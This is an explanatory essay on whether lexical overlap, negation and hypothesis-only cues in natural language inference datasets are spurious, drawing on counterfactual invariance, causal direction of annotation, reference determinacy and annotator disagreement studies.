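# Are Lexical Overlap, Negation and Hypothesis-Only Cues Spurious? What a Counterfactual Test Can and Cannot Decide

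## What are the three cues, and what does the counterfactual test ask of them?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of labelling whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is taken as true. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers have long used the task to measure how well a program extracts the meaning of a sentence.

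Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise does not establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. This last label assumes that both sentences describe the same dogs, which will matter later.

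Models trained on labelled NLI pairs often use cues to reach the right label. A cue is any input feature statistically associated with a label, whether or not it is legitimate evidence for that label. Researchers are most suspicious of three cues: words shared by the premise and hypothesis, negation words, and features of the hypothesis that predict the label without the premise. They usually call all three spurious, and they call a cue a shortcut when a model relies on it in a way they think the task doesn't justify. But a word like "not" does affect whether two sentences conflict. One way to tell whether a cue is legitimate evidence is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change the cue and consider whether the correct label should change too.

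### How the labelled pairs came about

The dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions of photographs but not the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The result was 570,152 pairs of captions.

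Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). They replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. In total, 387 workers produced 432,702 pairs.

In both corpora, a worker received a label and then wrote a hypothesis to fit it. Four other workers later judged each pair in only part of the data. With the writer's own label, this made five labels per pair, and the "gold" label was whichever one had at least three votes.

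| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | about 57,000 (10%) | 40,000 (9%) |
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual label matches gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label matches author's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from author's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

These figures are good for crowd work, but agreement varied by label. Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Nobody checked roughly nine pairs in ten, so their "correct label" is the one the writer intended. Among the checked pairs, the majority did not confirm the writer's label in about 9% of SNLI pairs and 7% of MNLI pairs.

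### Three cues, three complaints

Lexical overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and the premise entails the hypothesis. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge," the overlap is still complete, but the hypothesis no longer follows. A model that predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words will label both pairs as entailment and get the second wrong. The objection to this cue is therefore that it is fallible. McCoy and colleagues add that the training data contain so few counterexamples that training does little to correct a model that relies on it.

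The complaint against negation words is different. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) quote the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," which a worker had to contradict and did so with "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers did it that "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. The strength of the association therefore partly reflects how hurried people approach a writing task. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

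For the same premise, the neutral hypothesis was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the entailed one was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Writers can easily make a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose that the caption doesn't establish, or entailed by replacing exact details with vague ones, so someone who had never seen the premise could make a fair guess at each label. Features of the hypothesis that predict the label without the premise are called hypothesis-only cues. Negation words in the hypothesis are one example, though they also have a literature of their own. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the success of classifiers that received only hypotheses, across ten datasets, and concludes that if the hypothesis is often enough to find the label, a high NLI score is poor evidence that a system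 can tell whether one text follows from another.

The distrust still affects how datasets are built. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) presents a new Hebrew NLI benchmark whose makers create contradictions by applying fixed editing rules to entailed sentences. They dropped six of the rules, including verb negation, because a hypothesis-only classifier could tell the resulting contradictions from entailments.

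Gururangan and colleagues locate the problem in the distribution of the sample and say explicitly that an artifact does not make any particular example incorrect. They also warn against simply deleting the easy examples. The word "animal" in a hypothesis is a cue for entailment, but a dog is an animal, and a model that never saw such pairs might not learn that. So "spurious" has been used for at least three worries: that a rule sometimes fails, that an association comes from the writers' habits, and that a benchmark does not measure the ability it is named for. One of these can apply to a cue without the others.

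### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The counterfactual test comes from the study of causal models, whose vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example outside language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and how the knob is set. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put the meat on. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect. For example, there is no arrow from the igniter to the meat, because the igniter affects the meat only through the flame.

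An intervention sets one variable by force and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. Suppose the knob is on high, the flame is high and the meat is coming out well done. Someone then fixes the flame at low, regardless of the knob's setting. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. If we merely observed a low flame, however, we might well infer that somebody had turned the knob down. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under an intervention that did not take place, for example that the meat would have been rare if the flame had been low.

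Correlations do not settle such questions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night, so each helps predict the other, but changing the tide would not brighten the night, because the phase of the moon drives both. This makes the correlation spurious in the ordinary statistical sense, however reliable it is.

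### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this machinery into a condition on predictors. Let X be the input text, Y its label, and f the model, so that f(X) is the model's prediction. Let Z be some further factor that may affect the text. Write X(z) for the text we would have seen had Z taken the value z, with all else left fixed. Then f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

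f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z,

leaving aside cases whose total probability is zero. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, put it in terms of a film review: swap the name of an actor, keep everything else the same, and a model that predicts the reviewer's opinion should give the same output as before.

The condition must hold for each text separately, so an average over texts can hide a failure. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which the outcome is 1 if two fair coins differ and 0 if they match. Turning over one coin always changes the outcome, yet the outcome is 1 half the time whichever way that coin lies. A model can also be invariant without being competent. A model that answers "neutral" to everything is invariant to every Z, and when Veitch and colleagues penalised dependence on negation too heavily in an experiment on MNLI, their model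 returned one label for all inputs.

The harder part is X(z′), the text that never existed. "All else" cannot mean every other word, because changing Z may also change words later in the text. In the MNLI experiment, Z recorded whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, and Veitch and colleagues treated this as a stand-in for whether the writer had intended to use negation. In the earlier example of the woman with the bamboo sticks, removing the "not" and correcting the grammar gives "A woman is taking money for some of her sticks", which no longer contradicts the premise. But if the worker still had to write a contradiction and chose to do it without negation, the counterfactual text might be "A woman is giving all of her sticks away", and the label would stay the same. Which of these is X(z′) depends on the causal graph, and in particular on whether the label causes the text or the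 text causes the label.

### The label and the prediction

Changing a cue could change the correct label, the model's prediction, or both, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Veitch and colleagues define invariance for the prediction, but they note that our intuitions about such tests come from how the true label behaves. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the same term, "counterfactually invariant", for the label itself. In "the pizza was amazing", for instance, replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" may well reverse it. These are facts about English and about reviews, and they don't depend on any model.

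A tester first needs to know whether an edit changes the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which sets out a scheme for testing language models by their behaviour, has a test type for each case. In an invariance test, the edit preserves the label, so the prediction should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the label should change in a specified way, and the prediction should change with it. If the tester picks the wrong type, a model that predicts the label correctly will fail.

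*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows that a changed prediction can mean different things for different cues. Replacing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review just as positive, so a model whose prediction changes has used the name improperly. In contrast, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction. A careful reader would change the answer, but so would a crude rule that outputs "contradiction" wherever it finds a "not", so the changed prediction is not evidence of a shortcut. Exposing the crude rule requires a pair that contains a negation but has a different label, such as the premise "The shop is closed" with the hypothesis "The shop is not open."

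So the formula doesn't determine which factors should count as Z. Veitch and colleagues start with a Z whose information should not influence predictions, so someone must already have decided that it shouldn't. They write that whether a given dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst". For example, using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

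Researchers call correlations spurious on different grounds. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more papers objected that a correlation would not generalise to new data (126), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was one a human would not use (53). These grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same word. People use "not" to decide whether two sentences conflict, so a researcher who wants models to work as humans do would not object to a model using it. A researcher who cares about performance on new data may object, because the next group of writers may use negation less often.

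## Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Williams and colleagues give an MNLI example with the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." One worker wrote the hypothesis to fit a label. Four others then read the pair, and three labelled it a contradiction and one neutral. The writer's label therefore influenced the hypothesis, which in turn influenced the readers' labels.

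Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give a rule for inferring causal direction from such a history. If someone produced the label from the text, or the text from the label, whichever came first is typically the cause. Predicting the label is a causal task if the text came first and an anti-causal task if the label did. Some tasks can be either. Inferring intent from a message is anti-causal if people stated their intent before writing the message, and causal if strangers labelled the intent after reading it. The paper does not classify NLI, but NLI has the same ambiguity.

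Researchers have modelled the causation in both directions. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI as anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the text, because its makers told workers to write text that reflected a given label. In Joshi and colleagues' causal graph, a common cause, such as the writer or the meaning to be expressed, produces the words, and each word may then affect the label. Eisenstein also treats the text as the cause of the label in an example about reviews, but calls the distinction "somewhat vexed". The writer may have had the label in mind, or perhaps we should think of the annotator, who has to read the text to choose a label whatever the writer intended.

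### Both arrows in one dataset

MNLI supports both graphs, and its data files even store the two kinds of label separately. One field holds the label that the writer worked from. Four more hold the readers' labels, and these are empty for all 392,702 training pairs. The full order of events is therefore:

assigned label → hypothesis → readers' labels

The premise influences both the hypothesis and the readers. In MNLI, the training labels were chosen before the hypotheses were written, while each gold label used for testing is decided by five votes, one from the writer and four from readers. The two kinds of label usually agree, but they respond differently to interventions. Replacing the hypothesis before the readers saw it might have changed their labels, but not the writer's.

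The order of events is harder to establish for other tasks. Jin and colleagues class predicting a review's sentiment as anti-causal, because the sentiment led the reviewer to write the review. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer the direction from the reviews. They scored the sentiment of every sentence, then compared the star rating with the average over all sentences and with the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. If the rating was closer to the overall average, they inferred that the reviewer had weighed everything up in writing before choosing the stars. If it was closer to the average of the peak and the end, they inferred that a quick feeling had come first and the text had justified it. By this measure, 56% of the Yelp reviews ran from text to label and 44% from label to text. For app reviews, the shares were 39% and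 61%. This evidence is indirect, because it relies on a psychological finding about how people remember experiences and Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, stipulate the direction in about a sentence per dataset. They treat sorting news articles by topic as causal, because an article's content determines its category, and sorting film plots by genre as anti-causal, because the genre influences how someone describes the film. But a journalist on a sports desk also starts from a category, and a reader can assign a genre after reading a plot.

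Some evidence suggests that the causal direction affects learning. Jin and colleagues reason that the process producing a cause should carry no information about the process that turns it into an effect. Extra unlabelled texts should therefore do little for a model when the text is the cause, but may help when it is the effect. Published results differed in the way they predicted, with an average gain from unlabelled data of 0.04 points over 55 causal cases (text as cause) and 1.70 points over 50 anti-causal ones (text as effect). However, the gains varied widely, and they warn that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

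### Dividing the text into parts

Veitch and colleagues draw one graph for each direction. In both, a factor Z affects the text. Z and the label Y may also be associated without either causing the other. This can happen through confounding, where they have a common cause, or selection, where some combinations of Y and Z are more likely to enter the dataset.

Listing everything in a text that might matter to the label would be hopeless, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text only by its causal links:

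- Z does not affect the Z-free part, which may be linked to the label.
- Z affects the Y-free part, which has no causal link to the label.
- The shared part has causal links to both Z and the label.

Suppose Z is a worker's decision to use negation in a hypothesis. The premise belongs to the Z-free part, because someone else had already written it. The choice between "isn't" and "is not" belongs to the Y-free part, because it depends on the decision to negate but makes no difference to the label. The "didn't" in the girlfriend example belongs to the shared part, because the worker had to contradict the premise and chose to do so by negating.

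Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | (Z-free part, Z).

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Once we know Z and the Z-free part, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. They built such a case by attaching meaningless letters to common words like "the" in product reviews, with different letters for each value of Z. Negation in NLI doesn't meet the condition, because the label may depend on what the hypothesis negates as well as on whether it contains a negation. If the premise is that a debt is growing fast, "The debt will not grow" contradicts it and "The debt will not stay small" follows from it.

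### The independence signatures

We cannot observe the counterfactual text X(z′) in ordinary data, so we cannot check invariance there directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns, which they call signatures, that an invariant model must show. The derivation uses two facts about causal graphs, and the gas grill illustrates both.

Fixing an intermediate variable or a common cause removes the association that runs through it. If we already know the gas level, knowing the knob's position doesn't help us predict the flame. Fixing a common effect instead creates an association between its causes. The gas and the igniter are independent, but if there is no flame and the igniter works, the gas must be off.

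An invariant model can use only the Z-free part of the text, so its predictions must show whatever independence holds between that part and Z. There are three cases:

| Graph | Further conditions | Signature of an invariant model f |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | none | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| Causal | no selection; confounding allowed | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | no confounding; selection allowed; association purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

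In the anti-causal graph, the label is a cause of the Z-free part, and Z is associated with that part only through the label. Fixing the label removes this association, so predictions must not vary with Z among texts with the same label (the conditional signature).

In the causal graph, the Z-free part of the text and Z can both be linked to the label. Because the label is a common effect, it creates no association between them unless we condition on it. Predictions must therefore not vary with Z over the dataset as a whole, which is called the marginal signature.

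Selection changes this when a dataset includes mostly texts in which the label and Z agree. Z is then associated with the label and, through the label, with the Z-free part. Fixing the label removes that association, but it also links all the label's causes to one another, as in the example of the grill without a flame. The conditional signature is therefore valid only if Z is not connected to any other cause of the label, which is why the table lists no confounding and a purely spurious association as conditions.

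In MNLI, the label came first, and the instruction to contradict made negation more likely. Grunenwald and colleagues treat this as a separate mechanism, the label-generated shortcut, with an arrow from Y to Z. Neither confounding nor selection fits the association very well. Each worker wrote one hypothesis for every label from the same premise, so neither the worker nor the premise can be a common cause of the label and the negation. The conditional signature still holds with the arrow from Y to Z, because the Z-free part and Z are both effects of the label, and fixing a common cause removes the association between its effects.

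### A faultless model can pass or fail

The two signatures can give opposite verdicts on the same model. The following numbers are invented. A dataset has 100 hypotheses for each label, and negation is more common in the contradictions:

| Label | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 40 | 60 |
| Neutral | 10 | 90 |
| Entailment | 10 | 90 |

A model that labels all 300 correctly predicts contradiction for 40 of the 60 hypotheses with negation (67%) and for 60 of the 240 without (25%). Its predictions vary with Z, so it violates the marginal signature. But among hypotheses with the same correct label, its predictions are the same with or without negation. It therefore satisfies the conditional signature, as any model without errors does.

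A model would have to make mistakes to satisfy the marginal signature. To equalise the two rates with the fewest mistakes, it would mislabel 25 of the 40 negated contradictions, so that it predicts contradiction for 15 of the 60 negated hypotheses, or 25%. A crude model that labels every negated hypothesis a contradiction and gets everything else right makes only 20 mistakes. But it violates the conditional signature, because among the neutral hypotheses it predicts contradiction for all 10 with negation and for none of the 90 without.

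If we treat the label as the cause of the text, the faultless model passes and the crude one fails. But if we treat the text as the cause of the label and there is no selection, the faultless model fails. We can't use the conditional signature instead, because negation is not purely spurious.

This failure is mathematically correct, because a model that understands "not" does depend on it, and the marginal signature detects that dependence. The mistake would be to demand invariance. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that the label is not invariant to features such as negation, and that Veitch and colleagues' main approach and results assume purely spurious associations. This criticism is too broad for the signatures, since the conditional signature in the anti-causal graph needs no such assumption. It applies better to the claim that an invariant model is the best choice. Veitch and colleagues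 point out that an invariant model ignores the shared part of the text even where that part would be useful in every setting, and their proof that invariance is optimal covers only the purely spurious case.

### Why passing is not enough

Satisfying the right signature is necessary for a model to be invariant, but not sufficient. The faultless model satisfies the conditional signature, yet it changes its answer when we delete the "not" from a contradiction and the hypothesis becomes true. The signature concerns rates over groups of texts, which can hide failures of invariance on single texts, as with the two coins.

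Fawkes and Evans show how wide this gap is by proving that no set of independence conditions puts a lower bound on the share of texts on which a model's prediction would stay the same if Z changed. For example, if a model has two possible outputs and predicts each half the time whatever the value of Z, that share could be anything from none to all, and the observed data would look the same. Veitch and colleagues accept the gap as a basic limit of observational data and regard the signature as the closest available proxy.

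Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects, even indirectly. In MNLI, if the decision to negate can affect any word of the hypothesis, an invariant predictor could use only the premise. But every premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone gives no information about the label, and the predictor would do no better than guessing.

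The theorem allows exceptions, such as a dataset whose writers always expressed the assigned label, with or without negation, so that a perfect reader could recover it. MNLI comes fairly close, but its readers did not confirm every label.

### Two ways to remove "not"

The choice of graph also affects how a tester should edit a sentence. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding to a hefty sum. Deleting "not" gives "The differential will grow", which follows from the premise. This edit is a word intervention, which changes the cue and leaves the other words alone, even if the correct label changes. Joshi and colleagues automate such edits by hiding the word and having a language model fill the gap with a different one. A label-preserving rewrite, such as "The differential will stay flat", removes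 the negation but adjusts the wording to keep the correct label the same.

In the causal graph, the words cause the label, so a tester who changes a word has to allow the label to change too. In the anti-causal graph, the label causes the words, so the tester keeps the label fixed while changing the wording, as in the example of the woman who gives her bamboo sticks away.

The direction of the arrow does not settle the edit by itself, because we also need to know what Z is. It could be the negation word itself or, as Veitch and colleagues interpret it, the writer's intention to negate:

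| | Z is the word "not" | Z is the writer's decision to negate |
|---|---|---|
| Label assigned before writing | "The differential will grow"; the assigned label is still contradiction, which is now wrong | "The differential will stay flat"; the label is still contradiction |
| Label chosen by a reader afterwards | "The differential will grow"; the reader switches to entailment | Depends on what the writer still wants to express; if it is a contradiction, the reader's label stays the same |

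If Z were the negation word and the label came first, an invariant model would have to classify "The differential will grow" as a contradiction, which nobody wants. The anti-causal treatment of MNLI therefore makes sense only if Z is the writer's decision to negate. The word is an imperfect sign of that decision. For example, a worker who writes "The differential fails to grow" has arguably chosen to negate, but a short list of negation words may miss it.

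Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe the same difficulty with dialects. An editor who turns American English into British English should change "colors" to "colours". Whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether we think the writer's location affects what the text is about or only how it is spelled. If testers leave such choices to an annotator's intuition, they can't easily tell what a passing result means.

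A rewrite meant to preserve the label needs particular care, because its new words can change the meaning. "Will stay flat" is a stronger claim than "will not grow", since it also rules out shrinking. Both contradict the premise about the hefty sum. But the premise "The differential will shrink every year" would entail "will not grow" and contradict "will stay flat". The same substitution can therefore preserve one pair's label and reverse another's.

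Edits meant to preserve a label sometimes change it. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that a human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs that an automatic evaluator had already accepted. The reviewer found that 45 had kept their original label and the other five had shifted subtly from entailment or contradiction to neutral. In 50 edited online comments from a different task, only one label changed. A tester who assumes that every accepted edit preserves the label would therefore count some correct changes of prediction as failures.

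Feder and colleagues also worry that people who rewrite NLI hypotheses without negation may use another shortcut. If they usually replace a negated word with its opposite, opposites become the new sign of contradiction.

They also describe the complementary edit, which changes the label and leaves the other influences on the text alone. In the differential example, a worker who still wants to use negation but now has to write an entailment might write "The differential will not stay small." A model that relies only on the word "not" would give this sentence the same label as "The differential will not grow" and get one of them wrong. This edit is an intervention on the label in the anti-causal graph. In the causal graph, intervening on the label would leave the text unchanged, so a tester would have to describe the same edit as a change to the words.

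### Do words cause labels at all?

A philosopher might object to drawing a causal arrow from words to label. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise because of what the two sentences mean. No process leads from the word "not" to the contradiction, just as none leads from being an unmarried man to being a bachelor. In both cases, one fact holds in virtue of the other. If so, it looks like a category mistake to describe contradiction with the mathematics used for causal systems such as gas grills.

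The best reply is a footnote where Jin and colleagues explain what they mean by a cause. Manipulating the cause might lead the annotation process to a different effect, but manipulating the effect would not change the cause. The effect here is a label that a person recorded. Reading a sentence and choosing one of three labels is an event, and a different sentence can lead to a different choice. The same account works in the other direction, since a worker given a different label will write a different hypothesis, and neither direction requires meanings to cause anything.

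This reply is convincing for recorded labels, but it makes the label in the graph what annotators wrote down, including their slips and habits, rather than the relation between the sentences. Eisenstein's equation for the label has a term for random noise, which makes sense for annotators but not for entailment itself. Another MNLI pair shows the difference. Its premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Three readers chose neutral and one chose entailment. All four saw the same sentences, so the disagreement must come from the readers.

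Many researchers who use NLI want to know whether the hypothesis really follows from the premise, and they treat the recorded label as evidence of that. For them, deleting "not" is a way to compare two meanings, and it matters much less whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. They need to know whether the edit changes the relation between the sentences, which they can judge only if they have decided how to read both.

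## Which reading of the two sentences fixes the label?

"A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" if both sentences describe the same sinking. If they describe different sinkings, both can be true and the pair is neutral. The wording fits either reading, so an annotator has to assume one before choosing a label.

Bowman and colleagues used this example when they introduced SNLI, and they saw problems with either assumption. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, they will find contradictions only between broad universal claims. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both an appointment and a lunch. Similarly, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

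To solve this, they had workers describe a photo. A worker given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass" could safely assume that this was the most prominent dog in the picture, and probably the only one, and write a contradiction about it. Bowman and colleagues thought this greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning had already discussed the problem in *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, arguing that a system for finding conflicts between texts must first work out whether two passages concern the same event.

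In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use the term "reference determinacy" for the assumption that the premise and hypothesis refer to the same people, things and events. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction, but someone who read the two sentences in different newspapers would see no conflict. The assumption also makes contradictions easy to write, because a worker can just describe a different scene. This helps explain why "cat" became a sign of contradiction in a corpus with many sentences about dogs.

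### Deleting "not" under two conventions

Suppose the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "The boat did not sink in the Atlantic Ocean." A tester deletes "not" and repairs the grammar, which gives "The boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean."

| Convention | Label with "not" | Label without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences describe the same boat | Entailment | Contradiction |
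| They may describe different boats | Neutral | Neutral |

With reference determinacy, the edit reverses the label, so a model that gives both hypotheses the same label has made a mistake. Without it, the sinking in the Pacific is no evidence about the other boat, so the label stays neutral, and a model whose prediction changes is relying on "not" where the word doesn't affect the label.

We can add this to the causal graph in which the text determines the label. Let P be the premise, H the hypothesis and R the answer to whether they concern the same things. The label is then

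Y = g(P, H, R).

In the boat example, changing "not" in H changes Y if R is fixed at "same", but not if R is open. In a dataset built on reference determinacy, R never varies, so researchers can leave it out of the graph without noticing. The omission matters once someone uses the model on pairs where R varies.

Some pairs get the same label under either convention. For example, "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradicts "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic Ocean" whichever boat the writer had in mind.

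### Premises from somewhere else

Fact-checking is one use of NLI where R varies. The claim is the hypothesis, and a search engine supplies possible premises, many of which are about something else. Chen and colleagues built the RefNLI benchmark to test NLI models in this setting.

They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A RoBERTa model already trained on several NLI datasets then labelled every retrieved sentence against its claim. It often predicted contradictions even when the sentence came from a page about a different subject. The researchers hand-labelled a sample of 1,143 pairs for which the model had predicted entailment or contradiction and the sentence did not come from the correct page. Of these, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and 135 were ambiguous.

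"Ambiguous" means that the label depends on what the sentences refer to. For example, the claim "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001" is paired with a retrieved sentence saying that "he" made his in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the two conflict; otherwise, the retrieved sentence is irrelevant. Three of the researchers separately labelled a sample of 102 and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, so people can label consistently without reference determinacy, at least if they are experts who wrote the rules.

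Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, a Google language model from 2020, on five datasets separately and together. They also tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, with eight worked examples in its prompt. In the table, precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that the model labeled correctly. All figures are percentages.

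| Model and training data | Contradiction: precision | Contradiction: recall | Neutral: recall | Entailment: precision | Entailment: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, SNLI | 8.4 | 93.9 | 22.0 | 50.8 | 89.2 |
| T5, MNLI | 10.9 | 93.9 | 42.2 | 62.7 | 86.5 |
| T5, Adversarial NLI | 19.0 | 90.9 | 67.0 | 38.8 | 83.8 |
| T5, VitaminC | 19.6 | 83.3 | 67.4 | 29.0 | 83.8 |
| T5, FEVER | 6.3 | 13.6 | 66.7 | 12.7 | 67.6 |
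| T5, all five | 15.8 | 92.4 | 53.9 | 25.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8 | 59.1 | 90.5 | 56.6 | 81.1 |

The percentages imply that the SNLI model found 62 of the 66 contradictions, but only by predicting contradiction for 738 of the 1,008 unambiguous pairs. Gemini predicted it for 106 pairs, 39 of them correctly. Gemini recognised far more of the irrelevant sentences than the SNLI model did, but missed more of the contradictions.

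These error rates are higher than a fact-checker would see on ordinary search results, because RefNLI includes only pairs that the RoBERTa model labeled as entailment or contradiction. That model, which is similar to the ones tested, therefore got all 905 neutral pairs wrong. The tested models are also several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what models learn from the training labels than of what current systems can do.

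Even that lesson is hard to isolate by comparing training sets, because they differ in many ways. Chen and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They kept the mixture of five datasets but removed entailments and contradictions whose two texts shared few words (at most 15% of the distinct words in the pair), guessing that many of these labels depended on reference determinacy. After retraining, recall on neutral pairs rose from 53.9% to 69.1% and precision on contradictions from 15.8% to 20.3%, while recall on contradictions fell from 92.4% to 84.8%. They also rebalanced the labels, which may account for some of the change. Their filter treats lexical overlap as evidence that two texts are about the same thing, which is reasonable when nobody has established that beforehand.

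### Logical consequence or a reader's inference

People who agree on what the sentences refer to may still disagree about how much a reader is allowed to infer. In formal linguistics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, observe that researchers have rarely if ever tested language systems against this definition. The first challenges on recognizing textual entailment used a looser one, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person with common background knowledge would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true.

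Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch criticised that definition in 2005. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the three wanted it to limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference and to separate entailment from what a sentence merely suggests. Manning disagreed in 2006, arguing that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice. Manning wanted the judges to be careful and reasonably well informed, but not "semanticists or similar academics" (quoted in Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*).

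The field never formally settled the dispute, but SNLI and MNLI mostly follow Manning. His approach suits applications such as search, where a person would accept a very likely conclusion. Its weakness is that it has no independent standard by which a confident majority could be wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call it "entailment by democracy". They think it reasonable for studying how people use language, but they raise the same objection and add that a model could score well by copying common fallacies.

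One of their examples is "Some students managed to pass the exam." A typical reader would take this to mean that some students failed, although strictly the sentence is also true if everyone passed. For the typical reader, deleting "not" from the hypothesis "Not all the students passed the exam" changes the label from entailment to contradiction. By the strict standard, the label is neutral with or without "not". So whether "not" affects the label can depend on the choice of standard, even when the sentences are clearly about the same students.

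Dataset makers could record both standards. The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divides pairs already labelled true into "entailed", where the text cannot be true and the hypothesis false in any reasonable world, and "implied". If a text reports that somebody said something, the hypothesis that what they said is true counts only as implied. Neither SNLI nor MNLI makes this distinction, so testers who want to apply the strict standard to pairs from those datasets have to relabel them.

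### Why annotators disagree

If annotators bring different conventions to the same pair, their answers should form separate groups, whereas if they share one convention and sometimes slip, the answers should scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected enough ratings to distinguish these two patterns. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

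For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs the mixture had a second group with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the mixture used extra groups, these generally helped to predict the held-back ratings, and random slips would not produce groups that reappear among new raters.

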